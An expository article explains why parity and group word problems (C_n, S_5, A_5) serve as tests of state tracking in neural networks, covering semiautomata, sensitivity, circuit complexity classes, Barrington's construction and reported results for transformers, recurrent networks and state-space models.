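# Parity and group state tracking as a test of sequence reasoning in neural networks: why it is used and what it measures

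## State tracking, semiautomata and groups

State tracking is the task of computing the current state of a system from a sequence of updates to it. People do it when they follow a chess game read out move by move, or remember who holds which object in a long story. To test whether a neural network can do it, researchers often use a system with few states and few possible updates, where the right answer is unambiguous. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) argues that this lets the experimenter set the number of states and the length of the sequence separately, and keeps language understanding and memorised examples from affecting the results.

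The smallest such system is a light switch. The light starts off, and each input either flips the switch (1) or leaves it alone (0). At the end the light is on exactly when the number of 1s is odd, so the task is called parity. A richer system has three cups, A, B and C, in positions 1, 2 and 3. Each input swaps the cups in two positions, and the task is to find their final order. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) introduces the subject with the same light switch, and with five balls instead of three cups.

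### States, inputs and transitions

Both systems are semiautomata. A semiautomaton has a finite set Q of states, a finite alphabet Σ of inputs and a transition function δ, which gives the next state δ(q, σ) for every state q and every input σ. (An ordinary automaton has outputs or accepting states as well.) From a starting state q_0, a sequence of inputs σ_1, …, σ_T produces the states

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t), for t = 1, …, T.

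In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) use "simulation" to mean reproducing this whole list of states. For parity, the states are Even and Odd, and the transition function fits in a small table.

| Current state | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

For the input 1011, the state starts at Even. The first 1 changes it to Odd, the 0 leaves it there, the second 1 changes it back to Even, and the third 1 changes it to Odd again. The input has three 1s, so Odd is correct.

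The cups have six states, one for each order of the row. The input (12) swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, and (23) swaps those in positions 2 and 3. These two inputs are enough to reach all six states. The inputs refer to positions, not cups, so (12) turns ABC into BAC and CAB into ACB. Here is the row under three swaps.

| Step | Input | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | ABC |
| 1 | (12) | BAC |
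| 2 | (23) | BCA |
| 3 | (12) | CBA |

Applying the same three swaps in the order (12), (12), (23) gives a different final state. The second swap undoes the first, returning the row to ABC, and the third produces ACB. With the light switch, the order of the inputs never affects the final state. The sequences 1011, 1101 and 0111 all end in Odd because only the number of 1s matters.

### Transformations and the order of composition

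Each input maps every state to a next state, and most of the theory concerns this whole map rather than single transitions. In parity, the input 0 leaves both states unchanged and the input 1 swaps them. Applying the maps for a sequence of inputs in order gives another map from states to states. The transformation semigroup of a semiautomaton is the set of all maps that its input sequences can produce. For parity this set has two members, "stay" and "flip", although there are infinitely many input sequences. In *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models*, Terzić, Hersche and colleagues (2024) write "stay" as the 2×2 identity matrix and "flip" as the 2×2 matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones off it. Multiplying these matrices composes the maps.

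For the cups, the set has six members: the map that changes nothing, the three swaps (12), (23) and (13), and two maps that move all three cups round in a cycle. In the three-step run above, (12), then (23), then (12) has the same effect as the single swap (13). The number of states can differ from the number of maps. If a pea lies under one cup and only its position is tracked, the system has three states, but the swaps (12) and (23) still generate all six maps.

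Composition runs from left to right throughout, so ab means that a acts first and b second. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, also use this order, because sequence models process earlier inputs first. They label a permutation by listing where each object goes, so 42315 moves the first object to position 4 and leaves the second in position 2. In their worked example, 42315 followed by 12534 gives 32514. The first object goes to position 4 and from there to position 3. In the opposite order, the same pair gives 42531. Liu and colleagues compose from right to left, as many algebra texts do. The difference is easy to miss. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, use the swaps (12), (23), (12) as their example and give the state after the first two as (123), the cycle that takes position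 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. From left to right, that state is (132), which takes 1 to 3, 3 to 2 and 2 to 1. The final state is (13) either way, because the sequence is the same forwards and backwards. Checking one paper's labels against another's code therefore requires knowing which direction each uses.

### Semigroups, monoids and groups

A semigroup is a set with an associative operation, meaning that (ab)c = a(bc). Composing maps is always associative, so bracketing a chain of swaps differently does not change where the cups end up. A monoid is a semigroup with an identity, an element that changes nothing. In parity, the input 0 acts as the identity, and in the cup task, applying the swap (12) twice does, since it restores the row. Some authors, such as Zimmermann (2020) in *On Krohn-Rhodes Theory for Semiautomata*, include the empty input sequence, which acts as an identity, so every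 semiautomaton has a monoid of transformations.

A group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse, an element that undoes it. "Flip" undoes itself, and so does each swap of cups. The cycle (132) does not, but doing it twice more restores the row, so its inverse is (132)(132), which equals (123). Any one-to-one map on a finite set has an inverse of this kind, because if n repetitions return every element to its start, n − 1 repetitions undo the map. The transformations therefore form a group whenever each input maps the states one-to-one, even if the input alphabet doesn't include the inverses. A semiautomaton with this property is called a permutation semiautomaton.

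Three families of groups supply most of the tasks:

- C_n, the cyclic group, is counting modulo n. It has n elements, and parity is C_2.
- S_n, the symmetric group, consists of all permutations of n objects. It has n! elements: 6 for the three cups, 120 for five.
- A_n, the alternating group, consists of the even permutations in S_n, those that an even number of swaps can produce. For n of at least 2 it holds half of S_n, so A_5 has 60 elements.

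Every C_n is commutative, which means that ab = ba for all its elements, while S_n is commutative only for n ≤ 2. S_5 and A_5 are the smallest groups in their families that are not solvable, which means that they cannot be built up in stages from commutative groups.

Every permutation in a symmetric group has a parity. It can be written as a product of swaps in many ways, but the number of swaps is either even in all of them or odd in all of them. The row CBA came from three swaps, for example, but the single swap (13) gives the same row, and both numbers are odd. As Li and colleagues note, the parity of a sequence of permutations is the sum, modulo 2, of the parities of its members. Keeping only each permutation's parity reduces S_3 to C_2, a coarser group that algebraists call a quotient of S_3.

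The word problem expresses state tracking in algebraic terms. As Merrill and colleagues define it, the input is a sequence of elements m_0, m_1, …, m_k of a finite monoid, the answer is their product m_0·m_1·…·m_k, and a solution must work for sequences of every length. For parity, the elements are 0 and 1 under addition modulo 2, so 1011 has the product 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 1. A group's word problem becomes a semiautomaton if the group elements serve as both states and inputs, and the input g takes the state x to xg. The state is then the running product. For S_3, this is the cup task with each row of cups standing for the permutation that produces it from ABC. The only difference is that the inputs may be any of the six permutations, not only swaps.

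### A semiautomaton that is not a group

The group condition rules out systems such as a memory cell, which holds 0 or 1 and whose input either leaves that value alone or overwrites it.

| Current content | After "hold" | After "write 0" | After "write 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This memory cell is the flip-flop of Liu and colleagues with the two states renamed. It has as many states as parity, but the last two columns of its table are different. Each column of the parity table lists both states once, while the column for "write 0" lists 0 twice. That input therefore erases the cell's previous content, and no later input can restore it. The three maps form a monoid but not a group. The most recent write is enough to determine the final content, whereas in a group task no input erases the effect of earlier ones.

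An input that sends two or more states to the same state is a reset. Zimmermann uses the word only for inputs that send every state to a single one, as "write 0" does. An example of a reset in the wider sense is "step left" for a counter that moves along a line of squares with a wall at the left end. It moves the counter from square 1 to square 0 but leaves it in place if it is already on square 0, so it merges those two states and keeps the others distinct. A semiautomaton with any reset, even a partial one like this, is not a permutation semiautomaton.

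### How three kinds of network process a sequence

A neural network for any of these tasks first turns each input symbol into a vector, and at the end a readout turns the vector at a position into a predicted state. Between these two steps, the important differences among architectures are how information gets from early positions to late ones and how many operations have to wait for others to finish.

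The transformer, introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), has no state that passes along the sequence. Each layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every position. It takes the dot products of a position's query with the keys of all positions, scales and normalises them into weights that sum to one, and gives the position the average of the values under those weights. In language models, a mask restricts this average to the position itself and earlier ones. A feedforward network then transforms each position separately, and the next layer repeats the process with its own parameters. Attention alone ignores order, so the model adds a vector to each input that encodes its position. Each layer processes all T positions at the same time, so a transformer with L layers needs a number of sequential steps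 proportional to L, whatever T is. This count treats an average over T positions as one step. If each elementary operation can combine only a fixed number of values, the average takes about log T rounds. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts this at 16 to 20 rounds for inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens.

A nonlinear recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a vector h, and updates it at every position by the same rule, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t). In the simplest version, f multiplies the old state and the new input by fixed matrices, adds the results and passes each number through a nonlinear function such as tanh. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates that control how much of the old state is kept. The rule has the same form as the transition function of a semiautomaton, with vectors in place of a finite set of states. Each step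 needs the result of the previous one, so the standard computation takes T sequential steps for an input of length T. *ParaRNN* (2025) instead treats the T updates as a system of T equations and solves them together. *ParaTTT* (2026) describes such solvers as Newton iterations, which repeatedly correct an estimate of the whole trajectory of states, making each correction in parallel. How much time they save depends on how many corrections the network needs. In theory, about (log T)² rounds are enough if the numbers in the network carry only on the order of log T bits, and Merrill and colleagues estimate this at 256 to 400 rounds for the input lengths above.

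A linear recurrent network also carries a state from one position to the next, but its update has the form h_t = A(x_t)h_{t−1} + b(x_t). The matrix A and the vector b may depend on the input and never on the state. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba belong here: S4 uses the same matrix at every position, Mamba computes a diagonal one from each input. Gates do not by themselves take a network out of the family. Chung and colleagues, who call these updates affine, count a network with gates as affine when the gates depend on the input alone, and as state-dependent once they depend on h as well. The restriction buys speed, because two updates in a row collapse into one of the same form:

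A_2(A_1h + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2A_1)h + (A_2b_1 + b_2).

Matrices that act on column vectors are written in the reverse of the order used for group elements, with the first input's matrix on the right. Since merging updates is associative, a computer can merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. This procedure, called a parallel scan, takes three rounds for eight updates and about log T rounds for T updates. The same network can also run one position at a time, in T steps, which is how such models usually generate text. The scan takes fewer rounds but not less computation, because each merge multiplies two matrices, while each step of the sequential run only multiplies a matrix by a vector. Terzić and colleagues timed both methods on a one-layer model with dense matrices. At length 64 the scan was slightly slower, taking 1.91 seconds per training batch against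 1.82 for the sequential run, but at length 512 it was faster, taking 26.68 seconds against 77.27.

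## Why a group makes the state depend on the whole input history

In a permutation semiautomaton, the most recent inputs are not enough to work out the current state if anything came before them, whereas they may be enough in a semiautomaton whose inputs merge states. This difference is much of the reason to use parity and group tasks as tests.

### Different states stay different

Suppose two input sequences u and v of the same length lead from the starting state to different states, p and q, and the same continuation w follows both. Each input in w maps the states one-to-one, so applying them in sequence is also one-to-one. The final states reached from p and q therefore differ, however long w is, and knowing w alone is not enough to tell which one was reached.

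The same argument shows how many final states remain possible when the early inputs are unknown. Let R_t be the set of states that sequences of exactly t inputs can reach. Any single input sends different states to different states, so the size of R_t never falls as t grows. The light switch has one possible state before any input and two from the first input on. The three cups, under the swaps (12) and (23), have one possible order at the start, two after one swap, and three after two or more. If t unknown inputs come before a known stretch w, the final state can be any of |R_t| states. For example, if only the last 999 of 1,000 bits are known, both parities are still possible.

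The proof needs two sequences of equal length that lead to different states, and sometimes there are none. If all inputs act alike, the state depends only on the length of the sequence. For example, a counter modulo 3 whose only input is "add 1" permutes its states, but the number of inputs is enough to determine its state. *Effective Theories for Circuits and Automata* (DeDeo, 2011) describes such a one-letter alphabet as a "passage of time" operator. This cannot happen if two inputs send some reachable state to different states, because R_t then has at least two members from that point on. The cups have a milder version of the problem. Every swap turns an even arrangement into an odd one or the reverse, so the number of swaps determines whether the final arrangement is even or odd, and at most three of the six orders are possible at any given length.

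For the state to depend on the whole input history, each input must permute the states, which is also the feature by which DeDeo recognises group automata. Requiring only that the transformations form a group would admit a memory cell whose only input is "write 0". All its non-empty input sequences produce the same map, and that map alone forms a group, since composing it with itself gives itself, making it its own identity and inverse. Yet after any input the cell holds 0, whatever it held before. Zimmermann's convention of counting the empty input sequence also excludes this cell, because it then has two maps, "do nothing" and "write 0", and "write 0" has no inverse.

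### What merging states changes

The state of the ordinary memory cell depends only on the last write. If "hold", "write 0" and "write 1" are equally likely, the last ten inputs contain no write with probability 1/3^10, or about 1 in 59,000. A predictor that uses only those ten inputs is right almost every time, on sequences of any length. On a test set of random sequences, it would score almost the same as a predictor that tracks the state.

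A semiautomaton's state can stop depending on earlier inputs even if no single input is a full reset. DeDeo's example is a two-bit register. Each new bit enters on the right, shifts the existing bits one place left, and pushes out the leftmost. One input merges the four possible states into two, and a second merges those into one, so nothing of the earlier content is left.

DeDeo's register can also be described as a machine that reads a binary number from left to right and tracks its remainder modulo 4. For any modulus k, each new digit b changes the remainder r to 2r + b, modulo k. When k = 4, the last two digits determine the remainder. When k = 3, the remainder depends on every digit. The digit 0 swaps the remainders 1 and 2 and leaves 0 alone, while the digit 1 swaps 0 and 1 and leaves 2 alone, as in the game with a pea under one of three cups. Similarly, the last digit of a decimal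 number determines whether it is even, but divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits. In general, doubling modulo k is one-to-one exactly when k is odd.

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, found that whether an automaton merges states also matters for learning. An agent shared control of a hidden automaton with a random environment and received a reward only at the end, if the automaton finished in an accepting state. The tasks included remainders modulo 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Allchin then tested whether a linear classifier could recover the automaton's state from the agent's internal features. This test failed for 86 of 103 new permutation automata, although networks of the same kind could learn to report the state when trained on it directly. It also failed for some automata that merge states. Because a single reward at the end of an episode is a weak training signal, these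 results show what this sort of training finds but provide little evidence about what the networks could compute.

A reset doesn't always erase the whole input history. A memory cell and a light switch together form a system with four states. "Write 0" clears the cell but leaves the light as it was, so the state still depends on every flip since the beginning. An input that merges states removes the guarantee that the whole history matters, but the history may still matter, depending on the rest of the system.

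### Changing a single input

Knowing only a suffix of the inputs is not enough to determine the state. A separate fact, with a different proof, is that changing any one input changes the product of a sequence of group elements. Let a be the product of everything before the chosen input g, and b the product of everything after it, so that the whole product is agb. Replace g with a different element g′. If the product stayed the same, then agb = ag′b, and multiplying by the inverse of a on the left and the inverse of b on the right would give g = g′, a contradiction. In a monoid with resets, this cancellation fails because "write 0" has no inverse.

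Experiments often test only part of the product, in which case changing one input can leave the answer the same. Suppose the inputs are swaps of five cups and the task is to say where one particular cup ends up. Of the 10 possible swaps, 4 move that cup, whatever its current position. Replacing one of the other 6 with another of those 6 doesn't change the cup's final position. If a randomly chosen swap is replaced with a random different one, this happens with probability 6/10 × 5/9 = 1/3. In the remaining two thirds of cases, the cup goes to a different position at that step, and its final position also differs because later swaps never move two cups to the same position.

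Still, no suffix of the swaps determines where the cup is. Five positions are possible after the first swap, and each later swap permutes them, so all five remain possible. A task can therefore depend on the distant past without depending on every input in every sequence. This distinction does not appear in parity, because its two states correspond to its two group elements and changing any bit changes the answer.

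The loss can be much greater when the question has a yes-or-no answer. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random elements of S_5 and the question is whether the five cups are back in their original order. The answer is yes with probability 1/120. Replacing one input with a random different element always changes a yes to a no, but changes a no to a yes with probability only 1/119. The answer therefore changes with probability 2/120, or 1/60, even though the order of the cups changes every time.

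### Guessing from part of the input

In the standard version of the group task, knowing only part of the input doesn't help a predictor guess the final state, because every state remains equally likely. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), which trains small transformers on word problems, draws every input independently and uniformly from the whole group G. If every input except one, g, is known, the product is agb, where a and b are the known products of the inputs before and after g. As g runs through the group, agb takes each value exactly once, because cancellation rules out repeats. Since g is uniform over G, the product is too, even when every other input is known.

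The mutual information between the product and all inputs but one is zero. A predictor missing one input can therefore do no better than a predictor with no inputs at all. Its best guess is right with probability 1/|G|, which is 1/2 for parity, 1/6 for S_3 and 1/60 for A_5. Accuracy stays at chance until the predictor takes every input into account. The same holds for coarser questions, such as where one cup among five ends up, since all inputs but one leave its five possible positions equally likely.

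This version of the argument needs more than a group. The missing input must be independent of the others and uniform over the whole group. With only the ten swaps of five cups as inputs, all inputs but one narrow the final order down to 10 equally likely candidates out of 120, so a guess succeeds 1 time in 10. Unequal probabilities also help a guesser. If each bit of a parity sequence is 1 with probability p, then the number of 1s among k missing bits is even with probability

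(1 + (1 − 2p)^k) / 2.

If each bit is 1 with probability p = 0.1, someone who lacks one bit can assume it is 0 and get the parity right 90% of the time. With ten bits missing, the same strategy works about 55% of the time. The advantage over chance shrinks exponentially with the number of missing bits, but on short sequences it can be large enough to mislead.

### Sensitivity

Many functions outside group theory depend on every input too. The OR of 101 bits is 1 if at least one bit is 1, so confirming that it is 0 requires checking them all. The majority of 101 bits can depend on any one of them. But both are easy to guess. If the bits are random, a few of them will almost certainly include a 1, which makes the OR 1, and guessing the majority from 100 of the 101 bits is correct 96% of the time.

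Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, define the sensitivity of a function f that maps a string of bits to a single bit. The sensitivity of f at a string x is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes f(x). The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2^N strings of length N.

| Function of 101 bits | Largest sensitivity | Average sensitivity | Fewest bits that can settle the answer |
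|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 101 | about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ | 1 |
| Majority | 51 | about 8 | 51 |
| Parity | 101 | 101 | 101 |

For OR, only the string of zeros and the 101 strings with a single 1 have any sensitivity, and they are a negligible fraction of the 2^101 strings. For majority, only strings with 50 or 51 ones have any. They make up about 16% of all strings and each has a sensitivity of 51, so the average over all strings is about 8. This average grows roughly with the square root of N. Parity has sensitivity N at every string. The last column of the table shows another contrast that Amiri and colleagues draw. A single 0 settles the AND of any number of bits, and a single 1 settles the OR, but parity is undetermined until the last bit is known.

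The definition of sensitivity extends to group elements if we replace an input with a random different element instead of flipping a bit. The product of T inputs then has sensitivity T. By the calculations above, average sensitivity is 2T/3 for the position of one cup among five under random swaps, and T/60 for whether five cups are back in order under uniform inputs from S_5, so all three grow linearly with T but at very different rates.

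Whether a state-tracking task has this linear growth depends on whether its monoid is aperiodic. A monoid is aperiodic if, for every element x, there is some k with x^k = x^{k+1}, so repeating any input eventually stops making a difference. In the memory cell, a second "write 0" adds nothing to the first. A counter moving toward a wall stops when it reaches the wall. Repeated flips of a switch keep changing its state, so parity is not aperiodic, and neither is any group with more than one element. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), crediting Amiri and colleagues, states that the sensitivity of a word problem grows more slowly than n if the monoid is aperiodic, and at least in proportion to n otherwise.

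Amiri and colleagues use circuits to analyze yes-or-no questions that a finite automaton can answer. The class AC⁰ contains the functions computable by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates polynomial in N, where each AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. Aperiodic word problems lie in this class. An older theorem limits the growth of such circuits' average sensitivity to a power of log N. If the question lies outside AC⁰, the automaton must contain a modular count. There are then two blocks of input of equal length, u and v, such that u advances the count and v leaves it unchanged. On sequences built from these blocks, the answer depends on the number of u's modulo some k of at least 2, much as parity depends on the number of 1s. The criterion for general automata refers to circuits because each circuit handles only one input length.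 A counter that tracks only the length is periodic, but at any fixed length its answer is constant and its sensitivity is zero.

The linear growth is certain on sequences built from such blocks, but it can disappear on random sequences. If the light switch also accepts the inputs "set on" and "set off", its monoid still contains "flip", so it isn't aperiodic. But if "stay", "flip", "set on" and "set off" are equally likely, half of all inputs are resets, and on average only two inputs have no reset after them, so the average sensitivity is at most 2, however long the sequence. A group has no resets, so its word problem keeps its linear sensitivity on uniformly random inputs, which are the easiest kind to generate. This is a good reason to base a test on a group rather than on a system that merely contains one.

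### Parity as a probe

These properties make the task a good test of a network. With uniform inputs, a predictor that ignores even one input scores at chance, so local cues don't help. Accuracy reliably above 1/|G| on fresh sequences is therefore evidence that the whole sequence affected at least some of the answers. Tracking the state takes only one bit of memory for parity and seven bits for the 120 elements of S_5, so a network with hundreds of hidden units cannot fail for lack of memory. Correctly labelled data are also plentiful, since there are about 1.8 × 10^19 strings of 64 bits and a one-line program can label any of them without error. The results also matter beyond the test because transformers have difficulty learning highly sensitive functions on long inputs, and some real code is highly sensitive too.

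Parity entered the study of neural networks through a proof in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967). The paper analyses devices that decide whether a picture has some property by combining partial tests, each of which depends on at most k points of the picture. The device gives each test a weight and answers yes if the weighted sum of the results exceeds a threshold. A property's order is the smallest k that works for it. OR and majority have order 1, because the device only needs to count black points and compare the total with a threshold. Convexity has order at most 3, because each test can check whether two points are in the figure and their midpoint is outside it. Parity, which is whether the number of black points is odd, has an order equal to the number of points in the whole picture, so at least one partial test must depend on every point.

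The proof relies on symmetry. Parity stays the same when points trade places, so one can average the weights over all rearrangements of the points. The weighted sum then depends only on m, the number of black points, and it is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. It has to be above the threshold for odd m and below it for even m. As m runs from 0 to the number of points N, the polynomial crosses the threshold N times, which requires a degree of at least N. (The permutations in this proof rearrange the positions of the input. They are not the group that the inputs generate in a state-tracking task.)

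In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied perceptrons as the simplest machines with a clear claim to be parallel, having "no loops or feedback paths". They wanted to know when local evidence can settle a global question. Their theorem on parity holds for every choice of weights, so it limits what a perceptron can represent, however it is trained.

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to compute parity. Graves considered the task trivial for a recurrent network that receives one bit at a time, since the network only needs an internal switch that flips whenever a 1 arrives. The experiment therefore presented the whole input at once, as a vector of 64 numbers. A random number of them, from 1 to 64, were set to 1 or −1 and the rest to 0, and the network had to say whether the number of 1s was odd. An ordinary network with one hidden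 layer of 128 units got almost 40% of cases wrong, against 50% for guessing. It could score slightly above chance without a general method because some vectors had only a few non-zero entries. Graves then let the network repeat its update as many times as it needed before answering, with a small penalty for each repetition. With low penalties, the mean error fell below 5%.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested length generalization on 15 tasks, including parity and tracking the position of a walker on a cycle. They trained networks on sequences of up to 40 symbols and evaluated them on sequences of up to 500. On parity, simple recurrent networks and LSTMs reached 100% accuracy on the unseen lengths, and transformers reached 52%. Each figure is the best of ten training runs, because the aim was to find out whether an architecture can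 learn the right algorithm at all. A network that had only fitted the training lengths would not be expected to succeed at length 500, so the recurrent networks' score is much stronger evidence of a general rule than high accuracy on the training lengths would be.

Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) tested their Continuous Thought Machine, a network that runs through a series of internal steps before it answers, on Graves's version of the task. The input was again 64 values presented all at once, but the network had to give the parity up to every position, not just the last. With 75 or 100 internal steps, some training runs reached 100% accuracy, while the best LSTM of the same size reached 67%. Even a successful network had trouble with a sequence in which no value changed the parity, which would be the easiest case for a person counting along. Random test sets almost never include such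 a sequence, so a near-perfect average can hide this weakness.

LSTMs scored 100% in one of these studies and 67% in another on the same function. Much of the difference probably comes from how the input is presented, so a parity score is hard to interpret without that detail. When the bits arrive one at a time, their order already supplies the steps of the algorithm, and the network only has to learn to flip a stored bit at each 1. When they arrive all at once, it also has to learn to go through them in sequence.

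*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) tests a language model on parity, written as a story about people flipping a coin. The model has half a billion parameters and was fine-tuned on stories with up to 10 flips. On stories with 10 to 100 flips, a version that fed short written thoughts back into the network while it processed the text scored 98%, and a version without intermediate steps scored 55%. A version that wrote out a chain of thought after the story scored 12%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because its written steps often broke down before they reached a usable answer.

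The proofs in this section establish only that the result depends on every input. Amos and colleagues chose state-tracking tasks for a stronger property, that each step depends on the result of the previous ones. The usual way to compute parity has this property, but because C_2 is commutative, a network can also add the bits in any order and take the remainder modulo 2 at the end. Liu and colleagues showed that a single transformer layer can represent this solution, using attention for the sum and the feedforward network for the remainder. Whether a task allows such a shortcut depends on which group it uses.

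## Choosing the group: parity, solvable groups and S_5

Every group with more than one element gives a task in which no input makes the earlier ones irrelevant, but the groups differ in how much of the computation can be done in parallel. Parity, the C_2 task, only requires counting the 1s, which a fixed-depth circuit can do for inputs of any length. For S_5, nobody has found a fixed-depth circuit of reasonable size, and the standard conjecture is that none exists. Because a shallow circuit can compute parity, a network's failure on it may come from its training or numerical precision. A failure on S_5 may instead reflect a limit that no training can remove.

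### AC⁰, TC⁰ and NC¹

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. Its size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through, one after another, before it reaches the output. Depth measures parallel time, because gates that don't depend on each other can work at once. Each circuit takes inputs of one length, so solving a task requires a circuit for every length n. In the following classes, size may grow only polynomially with n.

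- AC⁰ is the class already met in connection with sensitivity, with a fixed depth and no limit on the number of inputs to an AND or OR gate.
- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The depth is again fixed, but a single gate can now count.
- NC¹ allows only gates with at most two inputs, and the depth may grow in proportion to log n.

AC⁰ lies inside TC⁰. TC⁰ lies inside NC¹, because two-input gates can count n bits in about log n layers and so replace a majority gate. *Ceiling of a Task* uses a 2023 result that places one forward pass of a fixed-depth transformer in TC⁰ if the network's numbers have about log n bits. With a constant number of bits, the forward pass is in AC⁰.

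The word problem of every finite group lies in NC¹ because a circuit can multiply the elements in pairs, as in the parallel scan. Each multiplication is a lookup in a fixed table, so 1,024 elements take ten rounds of constant depth. This also works for finite monoids, so simulating a semiautomaton is never harder than NC¹.

The groups differ in the circuit depth they need but hardly at all in the number of gates. In *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages*, Göller and Manuel (2026) study circuits of AND and OR gates, with no limit on depth, that answer yes-or-no questions a finite automaton can answer. They prove that the number of gates such a question needs is constant, roughly logarithmic or linear in n, and that every question needing fewer than linearly many gates lies in AC⁰. Deciding whether a product equals the identity is outside AC⁰ for every non-trivial group, so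 it takes a linear number of gates for both parity and S_5.

### Solving a group by counting

Parity and every other non-trivial group lie outside AC⁰, because their sensitivity grows faster than such circuits allow. This result depends on no conjecture.

Majority gates are enough to compute parity. With some extra inputs fixed at 0 or 1, a majority gate can test whether at least k of the n bits are 1, for any k. For 101 bits, one layer of gates runs this test for every k from 1 to 101. The number of 1s is exactly 7 if the test for 7 succeeds and the test for 8 fails, and the next gates check every odd number in the same way. A final OR gate outputs 1 if any of these checks succeeds. The depth is the same for every n, so parity is in TC⁰.

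A similar circuit works for any commutative group. Reordering the inputs doesn't change the product, which depends only on how often each element occurs, so a network that ignores order can still get every answer right. In C_5, for example, a sequence of three 1s, two 2s and four 4s in any order adds up to 23, which is 3 modulo 5.

S_3 is not commutative, but two rounds of counting solve it. Let s be the swap (12) and r the cycle (123). Every element of S_3 can take the form r^k s^f, where k is 0, 1 or 2 and f is 0 or 1. Moving a rotation past a swap reverses the rotation: sr = r⁻¹s. The product of the inputs r^{k_1}s^{f_1}, …, r^{k_T}s^{f_T} is therefore r^K s^F, with

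F = f_1 + f_2 + … + f_T (mod 2)

K = k_1 + (−1)^{F_1}k_2 + … + (−1)^{F_{T−1}}k_T (mod 3),

where F_t is the sum of the first t values of f. A circuit can find the parity of the swaps before each position, for all positions at once, and then add up the rotations modulo 3 with the resulting signs. Take the earlier cup sequence (12), (23), (12). Here (12) is s and (23) is rs, so all three values of f are 1 and F = 1. Only the second input contains a rotation, and one swap comes before it, so K = −1, which is 2 modulo 3. The product is r²s, or (13), as before.

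S_4 needs a third round. Its identity and its three double swaps, such as (12)(34), form a commutative group of four elements. Treating these four as the same reduces S_4 to S_3, which takes two rounds. The third round then uses two counts modulo 2 to identify the exact permutation. Any solvable group takes a fixed number of such rounds, so its word problem is in TC⁰. For S_5, the method works for only one round, which finds the permutation's parity. The remaining group, A_5, is not commutative and has no smaller nontrivial quotient to solve first.

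### Barrington's construction

In 1986, David Barrington proved that the word problem of S_5 is as hard as any problem in NC¹. His proof converts a circuit of two-input gates into a sequence of permutations of five objects. The product of these permutations is a 5-cycle, which moves all five objects in a single loop, if the circuit outputs true, and the identity if it outputs false.

An input bit x becomes a single element of the sequence, which is a 5-cycle σ if x is true and the identity if x is false. Negating an expression starts from a sequence whose product is σ⁻¹ if the expression is true and the identity if it is false. Multiplying the last element by σ changes the product to σ⁻¹σ, the identity, if the expression is true, and to σ if it is false.

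For AND, Barrington used a commutator, a product of the form aba⁻¹b⁻¹. With a = (12345) and b = (13542), multiplying from left to right gives aba⁻¹b⁻¹ = (13254), which is also a 5-cycle. The product includes a and a⁻¹ only if x is true, and b and b⁻¹ only if y is true. Here is the effect on five cups that start in the order ABCDE.

| Step | Row if x and y are true | Row if x is true and y is false |
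|---|---|---|
| a, if x is true | EABCD | EABCD |
| b, if y is true | ACEDB | EABCD |
| a⁻¹, if x is true | CEDBA | ABCDE |
| b⁻¹, if y is true | DCAEB | ABCDE |

If x is false, any b and b⁻¹ in the product are adjacent and cancel. The product is a 5-cycle when both bits are true and the identity otherwise.

The same pattern combines whole expressions when a sequence replaces each of the four elements. The new code for true is (13254), but the next gate may need a different 5-cycle. Replacing every element g of the sequence with θ⁻¹gθ, for a suitable permutation θ, relabels the five objects. This turns the code into any 5-cycle required and leaves the identity unchanged. OR can be built from AND and NOT.

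Each AND or OR makes the sequence at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth d becomes a sequence of at most 4^d elements. In NC¹, d is at most a constant c times log₂ n, so 4^d is at most n^{2c}, which is polynomial in n. Each element of the sequence depends on one input bit, so the translation takes almost no computation. Therefore, if TC⁰ circuits could solve the word problem of S_5, they could solve everything in NC¹.

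This also works in A_5, because 5-cycles are even permutations and relabelling keeps them even. Asking about just one of the five objects doesn't make the task easier. A 5-cycle moves every object, so the final position of any one of them is enough to determine whether the circuit's output is true.

In a commutative group, the commutator aba⁻¹b⁻¹ is always the identity, so true and false get the same code. In S_3, a commutator can code the AND of two bits, but the result is always a rotation or the identity. Rotations commute with each other, so the commutator of two such results is always the identity. In S_4, commutators are even permutations, commutators of even permutations lie in the four-element group of double swaps, and commutators within that group are trivial. The code therefore works for two rounds of nesting and fails at the third. Solvable groups are exactly those in which this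 shrinking ends at the identity, whereas every element of A_5 is a commutator of elements of A_5.

S_3 can get round this, but the sequences become very long. The commutator of a rotation and a swap is another rotation, so an AND can be extended one bit at a time, with each new bit coded as a swap. Each extension uses the previous sequence twice, which roughly doubles the length. An AND of 16 bits takes 98,302 elements this way, while S_5 can combine the bits in pairs and needs only 4⁴ = 256.

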